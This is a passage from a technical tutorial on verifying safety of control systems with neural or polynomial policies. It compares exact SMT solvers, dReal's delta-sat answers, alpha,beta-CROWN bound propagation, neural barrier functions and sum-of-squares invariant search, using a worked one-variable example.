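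The number of rounds depends on the candidate solutions. If the linear solver had returned x = 1 and p = 5, the corresponding line would have bounded p only for x up to 1, and the method would have needed at least one more round. For a product xy with candidate values v and w, a useful bound is xy ≥ wx + vy − vw whenever x ≥ v and y ≥ w, which follows from (x − v)(y − w) ≥ 0.

An unsat answer is correct because every added fact is true for all real numbers. A sat answer is correct because the method has checked the actual products. However, the method is incomplete. For the constraint x² = 2, the linear solver proposes only rational values of x, none of which satisfies it, so the basic loop can run forever.

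### Which solver uses which method

Z3, from Microsoft Research, and Yices2, from SRI International, use NLSAT. SMT-RAT, from RWTH Aachen University, implements both NLSAT and coverings. MathSAT implements incremental linearisation, which its developers introduced. According to Promies and colleagues, cvc5 combines incremental linearisation with coverings.

| Solver | Main methods for polynomial constraints | Complete |
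|---|---|---|
| Z3 | NLSAT | yes |
| Yices2 | NLSAT | yes |
| SMT-RAT | NLSAT, coverings | yes |
| cvc5 | incremental linearisation, coverings | yes |
| MathSAT | incremental linearisation | no |

Here, a "complete" method is one that can decide any query with only ∃ quantifiers, given unlimited time and memory. Most SMT solvers have incomplete support for queries over the reals with an inner ∀. Nalbach and Ábrahám name yicesQS, which relies on NLSAT, as an exception. They also report that an extension of coverings to quantifiers ran faster than the existing SMT solvers on such problems.

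Another relative of CAD, non-uniform CAD, cuts the space into fewer cells by giving up part of the column structure. It could fail on non-strict inequalities such as ≤ until Nalbach and Ábrahám built the first complete implementation. In their experiments it was competitive for eliminating quantifiers, but coverings were still faster for deciding whether a solution exists, which is the task in most verification queries.

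### The worst case and small queries

The number of cells in a CAD can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so the exponent itself grows exponentially. Much of this growth comes from projection. Promies and colleagues give a formula for how high the degree of a resultant can rise. Two polynomials of degree 3 in every variable can have a resultant of degree 18 in each remaining variable. Projecting two polynomials of degree 18 can give degree 648, and the next projection can give degree 839,808. NLSAT and coverings usually avoid most of the cells, but their worst case is also doubly exponential.

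Deciding whether polynomial constraints have a real solution is easier than CAD's doubly exponential worst case suggests. The problem is NP-hard because real variables can encode any Boolean satisfiability problem, using the equation x² = x to force each variable to be 0 or 1. John Canny proved in 1988 that it is also in PSPACE, meaning that an algorithm can solve it with memory polynomial in the size of the query, and therefore in at most singly exponential time. CAD takes longer partly because it can also handle alternating ∀ and ∃ quantifiers, for which doubly exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Nalbach and Ábrahám nevertheless describe CAD as the only complete method in practical use.

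These bounds are not very informative for a query with few variables. In an inductive check, each next-state variable appears only linearly in its transition equation, so projecting it away amounts to substitution. In the running example, this produced a cubic with one root. A bounded check lacks this advantage because each intermediate state also appears cubed in the following equation.

The order in which CAD eliminates variables also affects its running time. If it removes x before y in the running example, it has to compute the discriminant of a cubic in x. After multiplying the equation by 10, this is −4000 − 27(10y + 2)². It has no real roots and so adds no cells here, but computing it and checking for roots is extra work. With more variables and higher degrees, computing such discriminants can take up most of the running time.

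Solvers also try faster methods first. Before SMT-RAT constructs a cell, it tries to explain the conflict with three such methods: eliminating variables from linear inequalities, narrowing the variables' ranges, and substituting solution formulas for low-degree equations. Promies and colleagues found that SMT-RAT constructed a cell in only 1,684 of the 12,154 instances in the standard SMT-LIB collection for this logic.

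### Recent work on explanations and coverings

Promies and colleagues made NLSAT faster by computing smaller cells. When a high-degree polynomial would form the boundary of a cell, their method puts a linear boundary between it and the sample. In the running example, NLSAT could exclude x < 1.25 instead of x < 1.2869. The new boundary is a short fraction instead of the root of a cubic, and projecting a polynomial against it only requires substituting a number.

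However, some bad values are left over. The next sample could be 1.26 and the next boundary 1.27, and the search could continue without ever reaching 1.2869. Promies and colleagues give an example in which NLSAT runs forever for this reason. To guarantee termination, they simplify a boundary only if its degree is at least 3 + n/5, where n is the number of cells simplified so far. The threshold eventually exceeds the degree of every polynomial in the conflict, so the solver goes back to exact boundaries.

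With a one-minute limit, this version solved 58 more of the 1,684 instances than the original, 30 of them satisfiable and 28 unsatisfiable. The gain on unsatisfiable instances is more surprising, because the solver still has to rule out the entire space using smaller cells. Approximating the boundary more closely, with tangents or several line segments, helped less than using a constant, because the coefficients were often long fractions that slowed later calculations. The same idea made almost no difference to coverings, which solved 9,975 of 12,154 instances with it and 9,964 without it.

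Another change to NLSAT enlarges the cells. In *Projective Delineability for Single Cell Construction*, Nalbach, Michel and colleagues (2025) noticed that a cell often ends where some root goes to infinity, even though that root never enters the cell. Their method treats plus and minus infinity as a single point that a root can pass through, and leaves out the leading coefficient that would have ended the cell there. It could omit this coefficient for more than a quarter of the polynomials they counted.

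The overall gain was nevertheless close to zero. With one way of choosing the projections, the new version solved 16 instances that the original did not and failed on 20 that the original solved, while both solved 10,141. Computing leading coefficients already took very little time. Discriminants took 55% of the time spent on algebra and resultants took 5%. These figures also help explain the gain from linear boundaries, which make resultants faster to compute but leave most discriminants unchanged. Promies and colleagues attribute that gain mainly to the simpler cell descriptions, which NLSAT can check later samples against more easily.

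Babatunde and colleagues shortened the conflict clauses for coverings. In the three-constraint example, y > x + 1 and y < 0 exclude one x interval, and y > 1 − x and y < 0 exclude the other. Each exclusion needs both of its constraints, so the conflict clause needs all three. In larger problems, several combinations of constraints may each exclude the same interval. The task is then to choose one combination per interval so that the clause contains as few constraints as possible.

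The method first applies two simple rules. If an interval has only one possible reason, the clause must include that reason. If one reason covers everything that another does and needs no additional constraints, the method discards the other. On problems that arose from SMT-LIB benchmarks, these rules alone settled 95.5% of the choices, and linear programming found the best answer to each of the rest in under a millisecond. These results cover only the choice of constraints, but Babatunde and colleagues expect shorter clauses to speed up the whole solver, because each one rules out more of the SAT solver's proposals.

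The most recent improvement to incremental linearisation is for whole numbers. In *Revisiting Incremental Linearization for Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic*, Dančo, Chvalovský and Janota (2026) added bounds for higher powers, like the line used for x³ above. Their solver found whole numbers with x³ + y³ + z³ = 79 (−19, 35 and −33) in about 20 seconds, while Z3, cvc5, Yices2 and MathSAT all failed to find a solution within three minutes. Over the real numbers the same equation is trivial, since x can be the cube root of 79 and the others zero. Some of the added facts, such as rules about odd and even numbers, also do not apply to real variables, so the result does not carry over directly to queries about a control system.

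### Competition results

SMT-COMP, the annual competition for SMT solvers, compares them on quantifier-free nonlinear real arithmetic, the logic of most queries about ReLU policies and polynomial models. In its single-query track, solvers have 20 minutes to decide whether each problem is satisfiable. According to SMT-COMP's *QF_NRA (Single Query Track)* (2024), Z3-alpha, a version of Z3 with automatically generated search strategies, solved 2,813 of 3,104 problems, followed by cvc5 with 2,788 and Yices2 with 2,693.

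The split between sat and unsat answers matters for verification because unsat is the one that proves safety. Z3-alpha solved more satisfiable problems (1,418 against 1,360), but cvc5 solved more unsatisfiable ones (1,428 against 1,395). All 316 of cvc5's failures and 271 of Z3-alpha's 291 were time-outs, so a solver that fails on a hard query will usually run until the time limit rather than quickly return "unknown".

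The model-validation track of SMT-COMP (2025) uses only satisfiable problems and requires the solver to return values that a separate program checks. In verification, this corresponds to finding counterexamples. SMT-RAT solved 2,090 of 2,777 problems and cvc5 solved 2,017. Yices2 gave 2,105 correct answers, more than either, but ranked below them because it also had an error score of 435. Users should therefore always check a reported counterexample by substituting it into the transition model. Checking an unsat answer independently is harder because it requires a proof from the solver.

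Most of the successes came quickly. With a limit of 24 seconds instead of 20 minutes, SMT-RAT still solved 2,024 problems and cvc5 solved 2,000. So if a search for a counterexample has not finished after half a minute, changing the encoding or the solver is usually better than waiting.

The ranking is less stable between years and tracks. In SMT-COMP's *QF_NRA (Model Validation Track)* (2024), SMT-RAT solved 2,471 of 2,766 problems, almost 400 more than a year later. Its time-outs hardly changed, from 164 to 161, so something other than lack of time caused the additional failures. Yices2 finished behind cvc5 in the 2024 single-query track, but it was well ahead in SMT-COMP's *QF_UFNRA (Single Query Track)* (2025), solving 47 of 48 problems to cvc5's 37. The QF_UFNRA logic adds functions that are constrained only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. All these solvers read the SMT-LIB format,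 so a user can run several on the same file and stop when one returns an answer.

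## Solvers that divide the state space and bound each piece

Exact solvers find where polynomials change sign, which becomes slow as the number of variables and the degrees increase, and doesn't work for a tanh policy. Other solvers instead compute a guaranteed range for each expression over a whole box of states. If the range rules out a violation, the solver discards the box. Otherwise, it cuts the box in two and tries again on each half.

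### Intervals on the running example

On [−1, 1] the policy is u = −2x, so the next state is

x′ = x + 0.1x³ − 0.2x

Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately and adds the results, which gives 1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.3. This is the same useless bound as in the first section. No single x reaches it, because the third term is largest at x = −1 and the other two are largest at x = 1.

Smaller boxes reduce this error. Cutting the positive half at 0.5 and 0.75 gives:

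| Range of x | Interval bound on x′ | True maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5125 | 0.4125 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.692 | 0.642 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 |

All three upper bounds are below 1, and the lower bounds are well above −1. The negative half mirrors the positive one, so [−1, 1] is invariant. In each row, the upper bound exceeds the true maximum by 0.2 times the width of the box, because only the term −0.2x is evaluated at the wrong end of the box.

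A single cut at 0.5 falls just short because of rounding. In exact arithmetic, the upper bound on x′ for the piece from 0.5 to 1 is 1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 1, which rules out a violation because a violation needs x′ > 1. But a computer can't store 0.1 exactly in binary, so a sound solver rounds upper bounds up, gets a result slightly above 1, and has to cut again.

Rewriting the formula avoids the cuts. In 0.8x + 0.1x³, both terms are largest at x = 1, so interval arithmetic gives the true maximum of 0.9 for the whole interval. Simplifying the transition model before calling such a solver is therefore worthwhile. Simplification helps less with a large network, where x passes through many units before it reaches the transition equation.

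Solvers of this kind also use the constraints to shrink a box before cutting it, which is called interval constraint propagation. A violation at the top requires x + 0.1x³ − 0.2x > 1, or

x > 1 − 0.1x³ + 0.2x

For x in [−1, 1], the right side is at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, so any violation must have x above 0.7. On [0.7, 1], the right side is at least 1 − 0.1 + 0.14 = 1.04. No x in this box is that large, so it contains no violations, and two rounds of shrinking have proved the upper half of the property without cutting the box.

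*Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) describes the complete loop, called branch-and-prune. The solver keeps a stack of boxes. It takes one off, shrinks it as far as it can, and drops it if nothing is left. If something is left and the constraint's value could still be far from what the query requires, the solver halves the box along one variable and puts both halves back. If the stack runs empty, the query is unsat. If the solver reaches a box so small that the constraints hold everywhere in it to within a chosen tolerance, it stops and reports that.

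### dReal and the meaning of delta-sat

That tolerance is the delta in dReal's answers. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, gave it a precise meaning. They weaken each constraint by delta, so that f = 0 becomes |f| ≤ delta, and ask for one of two answers:

- unsat: the original constraints have no solution
- delta-sat: the weakened constraints have a solution

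If the original constraints have no solution but the weakened ones do, the solver may correctly report either fact. Gao and colleagues proved that an algorithm can always return a correct answer in finite time if every variable has a bounded range. This holds for polynomials, sine, the exponential function and solutions of well-behaved differential equations. Finding a correct answer over bounded ranges is NP-complete even when the constraints include sine, which makes the exact problem undecidable over unbounded ranges.

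The proof uses a grid. Suppose the set is C = [−1.2599, 1.2599], as in the running example, and delta is 0.001. The slope of the closed-loop map is never more than 1.48, so if two states are less than 0.00017 apart, their next states differ by less than a quarter of delta. Evaluating the map accurately enough at about 15,000 grid points is therefore enough to answer the question for every state in between. With four variables, the same spacing would need about 5 × 10¹⁶ points, so practical solvers use branch-and-prune, which uses small boxes only where they are needed.

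An unsat answer from dReal proves that the model has no violation, just as it would from an exact solver. A delta-sat answer does not prove that a violation exists, and this matters near the tipping point. From x = 1.2599, the next state is about 1.25989, so C is invariant with a margin of only 0.00001. The violation query requires x′ > 1.2599. With delta = 0.001, the weakened query requires only x′ ≥ 1.2589, which the next state from x = 1.2599 satisfies. The solver may therefore return delta-sat for a set that is invariant.

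The slightly larger set [−1.26, 1.26] isn't invariant, because the state 1.26 leads to about 1.26004. The solver must return delta-sat here, since unsat would be wrong. It can also return delta-sat for the smaller set, so the user cannot tell from that answer which set is invariant.

A smaller delta, such as 0.000001, separates them, because even the weakened query then has no solution for the first set and the solver must return unsat. The required delta also depends on the encoding. If u and x′ stay in the query as variables, their equations may each be off by delta as well. An error in u is multiplied by a tenth, so the errors add up to 2.1 times delta, and delta has to be below about 0.0000047 instead of 0.00001.

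Gao and colleagues argue that a delta-sat answer is useful even when it's a false alarm, because a system that becomes unsafe under a tiny perturbation is hardly safe in practice. This argument is convincing for the set C, since the state would leave C from its edge if the actuator were 0.01% weaker than in the model.

The argument is weaker for long horizons, because the solver may use a new error at every step. Suppose the running example starts in [−1.259, 1.259] and every state beyond ±1.5 is unsafe. In the model, every run from this interval shrinks towards zero. But if each step may be off by 0.001, a run from 1.259 can cross the tipping point at the second step and pass 1.5 at the fourteenth, so a 14-step check with delta = 0.001 can return delta-sat. This result is a real warning only if the actual system could be disturbed in this way, and delta was chosen for the solver's convenience,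 not from measurements. Delta also has the same value for constraints in metres and constraints in radians. It's better to put the real disturbance into the query with its own bound and keep delta much smaller.

### What to do with a delta-sat answer

The first step is to check whether the reported violation is real. dReal returns a small box, so the user picks a state from it and computes the policy's action and the next state in exact arithmetic. For C = [−1.3, 1.3], the state 1.3 leads to 1.3197, which is outside C, so the violation is real.

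Another method makes the solver do this check. Kong and colleagues strengthen the violation by slightly more than the solver's tolerance. Instead of x′ > 1.3, one asks for x′ ≥ 1.302, with x′ replaced by its formula in x and delta = 0.001. A delta-sat answer then guarantees x′ ≥ 1.301 for some state, which is a real violation. (If the transition keeps its own equations, the extra amount has to cover their errors too.)

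For [−1.26, 1.26], the strengthened query is unsat because no state leaves that set by more than 0.00004. The original query is delta-sat. Together, these answers show only that any violation is smaller than 0.002. Reducing delta can settle such a case but requires more boxes. Trying a different set is often easier. With C = [−1.2, 1.2], the margin is 0.0272, so a delta of 0.001 is easily small enough for an unsat answer.

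Kong and colleagues developed the strengthening for queries with an inner ∀, such as the earlier query for a state from which every allowed action leads out of C. Take C = [−1.2, 1.2]. Their solver searches for an action that keeps some state inside C, then discards every state that this action keeps inside. The action −2 keeps all states from about −0.92 to 1.2 inside C, and the action 2 keeps the rest inside. No states remain in the box, so the query is unsat, which means every state in C has a safe action.

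Numerical errors can make this loop stop early and wrongly return delta-sat. This can happen when the solver accepts an action that only almost keeps the state inside, because that action may discard nothing. Strengthening the inner query by more than its own tolerance but less than the outer delta prevents this.

### Linear bounds instead of intervals

Interval arithmetic does not track how each quantity depends on x. Linear bound propagation keeps part of that information by bounding every operation between two linear functions of its inputs. alpha,beta-CROWN, a verifier built for neural networks, combines these bounds with splitting of the state space. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, explains how to apply it to a closed loop. The user writes the policy, the transition model and the property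 as a single function F, and the verifier tries to prove that F is positive everywhere in a box.

The running example with C = [−1.2, 1.2] shows the mechanism. Here F is 1.2 − x′, so the verifier needs an upper bound on

x′ = x + 0.1x³ + 0.1u

It works backwards from the output and replaces each nonlinear operation by a straight line, until only x is left. For the policy u = 2 − relu(2x + 2) + relu(2x − 2), both units can switch on this interval. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from L < 0 to U > 0, then

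αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L)

for any α between 0 and 1. The input of the second unit ranges from −4.4 to 0.4, so its output is at most x/6 + 0.2. The first unit has a minus sign in front of it, so an upper bound on u needs the lower line. With α = 1 this line is 2x + 2, and

u ≤ 2 − (2x + 2) + x/6 + 0.2 = 0.2 − (11/6)x

Polynomial terms need bounds on products. If x is at most Uₓ and y is at least L_y, then (Uₓ − x)(y − L_y) ≥ 0, and multiplying this out gives

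xy ≤ L_y·x + Uₓ·y − Uₓ·L_y

This is one of the four McCormick inequalities, two of which bound the product from below. The other three come from the other pairs of limits. All four resemble the linear facts that incremental linearisation adds, but they come from the limits of the box instead of a failed candidate solution. For the cubic term, let y be x², which lies between 0 and 1.44. The inequality then gives x³ ≤ 1.2x² ≤ 1.728.

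Putting the pieces together,

x′ ≤ x + 0.1728 + 0.02 − (11/60)x = (49/60)x + 0.1928

This is largest at x = 1.2, where it equals the true maximum, 1.1728. A single box is enough for the proof. Plain interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.6128 on the same box and succeeds only once the outermost box is narrower than about 0.136.

With α = 0, the linear bound is 1.6128, the same as the interval bound. The lower side of the proof needs the opposite choice for the second unit, α = 0, so no fixed rule suits every case. The "alpha" in the verifier's name refers to optimising these slopes to tighten the bound. The "beta" refers to multipliers that the verifier optimises when it splits on whether a unit is on or off, instead of splitting the box of states.

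The example is favourable because its worst state is at a corner of the box, where the lines touch the functions they bound. In general, the worst state can lie anywhere in the box, and the verifier has to cut the box into smaller ones. Cutting helps more with linear bounds than with intervals because, for smooth functions, the error of a linear bound shrinks with the square of the box's width. Halving the width therefore divides the error by four, compared with two for intervals.

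alpha,beta-CROWN does the cheap work first. It searches for a counterexample by following gradients from many starting points, then tries to prove the property with one pass of bounds, and cuts boxes only if both attempts fail. It can cut the longest side, or the side where width times the slope of the linear bound is largest, which is usually better. A graphics processor computes the bounds for tens of thousands of boxes at once. If the time runs out, the answer is unknown.

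Li and colleagues also provide an interface that accepts dReal scripts after a change to the import line. They say alpha,beta-CROWN can handle many of the problems dReal handles and scales much better, but the tutorial contains no timing comparison.

### Invariants that aren't boxes

A verifier of this kind accepts only boxes as input, but an invariant is usually a set of the form {V(x) < ρ} for some function V. Requiring V to decrease everywhere in a box B around that set is again too strict. For example, with V(x) = x² and B = [−1.5, 1.5], V increases on the transition from x = 1.5, even though {V < 1.44} is an invariant.

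Li and colleagues therefore exempt the states outside the invariant. For every x in B, the verifier has to prove

(V decreases and x′ is in B)  or  V(x) ≥ ρ

The state 1.5 now passes because V(1.5) = 2.25 is above 1.44. A box wholly outside the invariant passes for the same reason, and a box wholly inside must satisfy the decrease condition. A box that crosses the boundary can pass if V also decreases slightly beyond it, as it does here up to the tipping point at 1.26. With ρ = 1.2599², however, the boxes at the boundary would have to be about 0.00002 wide.

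The target state causes a similar problem, because V doesn't decrease there. In any box around the target, the change in V comes arbitrarily close to zero, so dividing the box further never gives a strictly negative bound. A solver can allow a tolerance such as 0.000001, but V may then increase by that amount in a step. For continuous time, the tutorial leaves out a small region around the target and proves that every run from the larger set enters that region in finite time. This is weaker than convergence to the exact target, but usually sufficient for engineering purposes.

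Continuous-time conditions also contain the gradient of V or of a barrier function. If that function is a neural network, the verifier adds the chain-rule steps to the computation and bounds the gradient like any other expression. The rate of change is a sum of products of gradient and dynamics components, which the verifier can bound with the McCormick inequalities.

### Neural control barrier functions

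*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest published comparison with dReal, on control barrier functions represented by tanh networks. A control barrier function B is positive inside the set the system must stay in and negative at every unsafe state. At each state in the set, some allowed action must limit B's rate of decrease to a fixed multiple of its current value, so that B cannot drop below zero when such actions are taken. Verifying these conditions proves that a safe action exists, but not that a particular policy chooses it. For a system without an action input, such as a closed loop with the policy already substituted, B is an ordinary barrier certificate with the sign reversed.

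The action enters the dynamics linearly, so its best value is always at an end of its range. To check whether a suitable action exists, the verifier only has to compare the ends, with no inner search.

The method divides the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three). On each simplex, it bounds the network and its gradient by linear functions and encloses the dynamics with Taylor expansions, as Mathiesen and colleagues did on boxes. If the lower bound shows that the condition holds, that simplex is verified. If the upper bound shows that the condition fails, the method has found a real counterexample. Otherwise, it splits the simplex along its longest edge.

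Vertovec and colleagues gave dReal the same trained networks on the four systems without an action:

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Regions | Time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| Barrier 3 | 2 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| Barrier 4 (aircraft and obstacle) | 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
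| 2D control | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | – |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | – |

The method certified the whole state space in all six cases. dReal took more than 300 times as long in the cases it finished. Part of this speedup comes from the graphics processor, a GTX 1060, although it was an inexpensive consumer card and already old at the time.

The Darboux, Barrier 3 and 2D control systems have polynomial dynamics. For example, Barrier 3 is dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x − y + x³/3. Exact solvers still can't handle these queries as they stand, because the networks use tanh.

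In the table, the time per region grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Darboux's network has 16 times as many weights between its hidden layers as the networks with two layers of 64, and each of its regions took 10 to 14 times as long as those of Barriers 2 and 3. The number of regions is the larger problem. For networks of the same size, it rose from a few thousand with two state variables to 25,000 with three and three million with four. The systems also differ in difficulty, which contributes to the rise, but an increase is expected when a solver divides a space with more dimensions.

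Tighter bounds reduce the number of regions. *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that the usual linear bounds on the gradients of tanh networks are too loose. Their tool, LightCROWN, tightens them by using the known shape of the activation function, and raised the success rate to as much as 100% on systems such as a pendulum and a planar quadrotor. For ReLU networks, earlier methods loosened the bounds by using interval arithmetic to multiply the gradient by the dynamics. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (2024) presents a method that keeps the bounds linear in the state through that product as well.

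### When cutting works and when it stalls

These solvers are the better choice when the query contains non-polynomial functions, the policy or certificate is a large network, or the polynomials have a high degree. For a pendulum, they can use sin φ directly, without a Taylor polynomial or extra variables for sine and cosine. But they need a bounded range for every variable and enough margin between the closed loop and a violation.

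dReal may be unable to verify an invariant that holds with zero margin. In the running example, the interval [−1, 1] is still invariant with a disturbance of up to 0.1, but the largest next state is exactly 1. An exact solver returns unsat. dReal can return delta-sat however small delta is, because the weakened query always has a solution at x = 1 with the largest disturbance. Reducing the disturbance bound to 0.09 leaves a margin of 0.01, and dReal then has to return unsat with x′ substituted and delta = 0.001.

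A thin but positive margin takes little computation to handle in one dimension. Even for C = [−1.2599, 1.2599], intervals need only one box about 0.00005 wide at the edge, and the boxes can grow quickly further in. With more variables, the margin may be thin along a whole surface. Covering a surface with sides of length 1 using boxes 0.001 wide takes about 1,000 boxes with two state variables and about a billion with four.

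Equality constraints cause a similar problem. An equation such as s² + c² = 1 describes a curve, and a solver can discard the boxes that miss it, but any box the curve crosses contains both points that satisfy the equation and points that don't. If the solver divides the square from −1 to 1 into boxes with sides of 0.01, about 800 of the 40,000 boxes touch the circle, and the other constraints have to rule out all of them. If the query has a solution, the solver may be unable to confirm it numerically. For x³ = 2, the boxes close in on the cube root of 2, but no floating-point number satisfies the equation exactly. The best remedy is to remove equalities by substitution. alpha,beta-CROWN does this with the transition equations by computing the next state from x instead of treating it as an unknown.

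The number of state variables limits these solvers the most. Cutting each side of a box into ten pieces gives a million boxes for six variables and 10¹² for twelve. At the speed of the cart-pole experiment, about 1,400 regions per second, checking 10¹² boxes would take more than 20 years. Adaptive cutting needs far fewer boxes where the margin is wide, and faster hardware helps, but neither stops the number of boxes from growing exponentially with the number of variables. An exact solver is often quicker for a polynomial query with few variables and a tight margin, because it computes the boundary instead of approximating it with smaller and smaller boxes.

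## Finding an invariant

The solvers described so far check a proposed set. A person can find an invariant for one state variable by trying a few intervals, but guessing a suitable region by hand is rarely practical with four variables, so a program has to search for it. Searching is harder than checking because the program must find numbers that work for every state at once.

### Unknown coefficients

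The usual approach fixes the form of a barrier certificate E and leaves its coefficients open. With two state variables x and y and degree 4, E has 15 terms:

E(x, y) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂y + … + c₁₄y⁴

To find an invariant, the solver must decide whether there are coefficients for which all states satisfy the invariant conditions, so the query has an ∃ followed by a ∀, whereas in a check the coefficients are known and the solver looks for a single bad state. CAD can answer ∃∀ queries. In the running example, with initial states [−1, 1], unsafe states beyond ±1.5 and the form E(x) = x² − r, CAD would eliminate x and return 1 ≤ r ≤ 1.587, where the upper limit is the square of the tipping point. But for the two-variable certificate it would have to handle 17 variables, 15 of them coefficients, and its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

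Sum-of-squares (SOS) programming removes the ∀ by searching for an algebraic identity, which holds for every state but requires matching only finitely many coefficients.

### Sums of squares

A square is never negative, so a polynomial that equals a sum of squared polynomials is never negative either. In the running example, the interval [−1, 1] is invariant if 1 − x′² is at least zero whenever 1 − x² is. Inside the interval x′ = 0.8x + 0.1x³, and the following identity proves the claim:

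1 − (0.8x + 0.1x³)² = 0.19 + (0.81 + 0.17x² + 0.01x⁴)(1 − x²)

The identity can be checked by hand by expanding both sides. The left side is 1 − 0.64x² − 0.16x⁴ − 0.01x⁶. On the right, the constants add up to 0.19 + 0.81 = 1, the x² terms to 0.17 − 0.81 = −0.64, and the x⁴ terms to 0.01 − 0.17 = −0.16, which leaves −0.01x⁶. The bracket with three terms is the sum of squares 0.9² + (√0.17·x)² + (0.1x²)², so it is never negative, and 1 − x² isn't negative on the interval. So 1 − x′² is at least 0.19, and |x′| is at most 0.9, the same bound as in the first section.

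The bracketed expression is called a multiplier. It limits the claim to the interval, because outside the interval 1 − x² is negative and the identity no longer implies that 1 − x′² is positive.

A computer finds such squares with a matrix. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (Ren and Zhao, 2026) gives the standard form, which writes the polynomial as mᵀWm. Here m is a vector of the monomials up to half the polynomial's degree, and W is a symmetric matrix called the Gram matrix. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such W is positive semidefinite, meaning vᵀWv is at least zero for every vector v. Any positive semidefinite W factors as LᵀL, and each row of L gives one square.

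For the multiplier above, m is (1, x, x²). Matching coefficients gives W₁₁ = 0.81, W₃₃ = 0.01, W₁₂ = W₂₃ = 0 and W₂₂ + 2W₁₃ = 0.17. This leaves W₁₃ free, and W is positive semidefinite for any W₁₃ from −0.09 to 0.085. Setting W₁₃ = 0 gives the squares already mentioned, and setting W₁₃ = −0.09 gives the same polynomial as (0.9 − 0.1x²)² + 0.35x².

Finding a positive semidefinite matrix that satisfies linear equations is a semidefinite program. The positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set, so any locally best solution is also globally best. Mosek and similar solvers handle problems of moderate size efficiently. They compute with rounded numbers, so the identity they return usually holds only approximately and needs a separate check.

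The identity above uses u = −2x, which is the policy only between −1 and 1. A larger interval needs an identity for each linear region of the policy that it touches. For C = [−1.2, 1.2], the region from 1 to 1.2 has x′ = x + 0.1x³ − 0.2, and its upper bound follows from

1.2 − x′ = 0.0272 + (1.108 + 0.1(x + 0.6)²)(1.2 − x)

The constant 0.0272 is the margin at x = 1.2. A network with thousands of regions would need thousands of such identities, so the method suits policies with few cases.

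Failure to find an identity does not show that a polynomial is negative somewhere. Every polynomial in one variable that is never negative is a sum of squares, but this is not true with two variables. For example, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is never negative, and Theodore Motzkin showed in the 1960s that it is not a sum of squares. Putinar's theorem guarantees an identity with SOS multipliers if the polynomial is strictly positive on a bounded set whose description makes the bound explicit. But the multipliers may need a very high degree. Ren and Zhao note that the known bound on this degree is exponential, so practical tools fix a low degree and stop if it isn't enough.

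The theorem does not cover unbounded sets. *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains* (2023) closes this gap for differential equations by using homogenisation, which adds a variable to give all terms the same degree.

### Solving for the certificate

These identities used a known E(x) = x² − 1. Finding E means treating its coefficients as unknowns too and writing an identity for each invariant condition. *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2019) sets this up as a semidefinite program and uses it to find a degree-4 certificate for a system with two variables. The solver computes E and all the multipliers together, provided that no unknown multiplies another.

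The condition that no step leaves the set breaks this rule. It requires E(x′) ≤ 0 whenever E(x) ≤ 0, and its identity is

−E(x′) = s(x) + λ(x)·(−E(x))

where s and λ are sums of squares. In the running example, s is 0.19 and λ is 0.81 + 0.17x² + 0.01x⁴. If E is unknown too, the product λE contains products of unknown coefficients. The problem is then no longer convex, and solving it is NP-hard in general.

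A common remedy is to choose λ in advance. Setting it to 1 gives the condition E(x′) ≤ E(x), which Zhu and colleagues use. The running example satisfies it on [−1, 1], because

E(x) − E(x′) = 0.19x² + (0.17x² + 0.01x⁴)(1 − x²)

This identity also shows that x² shrinks by at least 0.19x² in each step, so it proves the Lyapunov condition as well.

Choosing λ = 1 can rule out every certificate. Suppose the running example has a disturbance of up to 0.1, which leaves [−1, 1] invariant. From 0, the disturbance can move the state to any point in [−0.1, 0.1], and from each of these points another disturbance can bring it back to 0. If E may never increase, it must have the same value at all these points. A polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, so no useful E exists. If the condition is instead E(x′) ≤ 0.9E(x), then E(x) = x² − 1 satisfies it. E is negative inside the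 set, so 0.9E(x) is slightly larger than E(x). This allows E to increase slightly but not to become positive.

One can also choose E first and solve for λ, since the problem is convex when only one of the two is unknown. This requires a good guess for E.

### From a neural policy to a verified program

Zhu and colleagues built a complete method around the convex search. Their neural policies had between 440 and 2,100 hidden units, too many for 2019 verifiers to handle in a proof over unlimited time. So they used each network only as a teacher for a linear program, such as u = θ₁x + θ₂y for a system with two state variables.

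The search starts with all θ at zero. In each round it creates two programs, one by adding a small random vector to θ and the other by subtracting it, and runs both in the simulator. It scores each program by how closely its actions match the network's in the states it visits, with a large penalty for unsafe states. It then moves θ towards the better program. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, the search found the program −12.05η − 5.87ω.

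Zhu and colleagues tried to find such a simple program directly for a pendulum with actions limited to [−1, 1]. Neither reinforcement learning nor random search on the reward succeeded, despite much tuning, but imitating a trained network did.

Mosek then searches for an invariant of the program, usually of degree 4. If it finds none, the method shrinks the start region and trains a new program for it. If it finds one, Z3 looks for an initial state that no invariant covers yet, and the next round starts from that state. When Z3 returns unsat, the invariants together cover all the initial states. Z3 checks only this coverage, so the correctness of the invariants depends on Mosek's rounded arithmetic.

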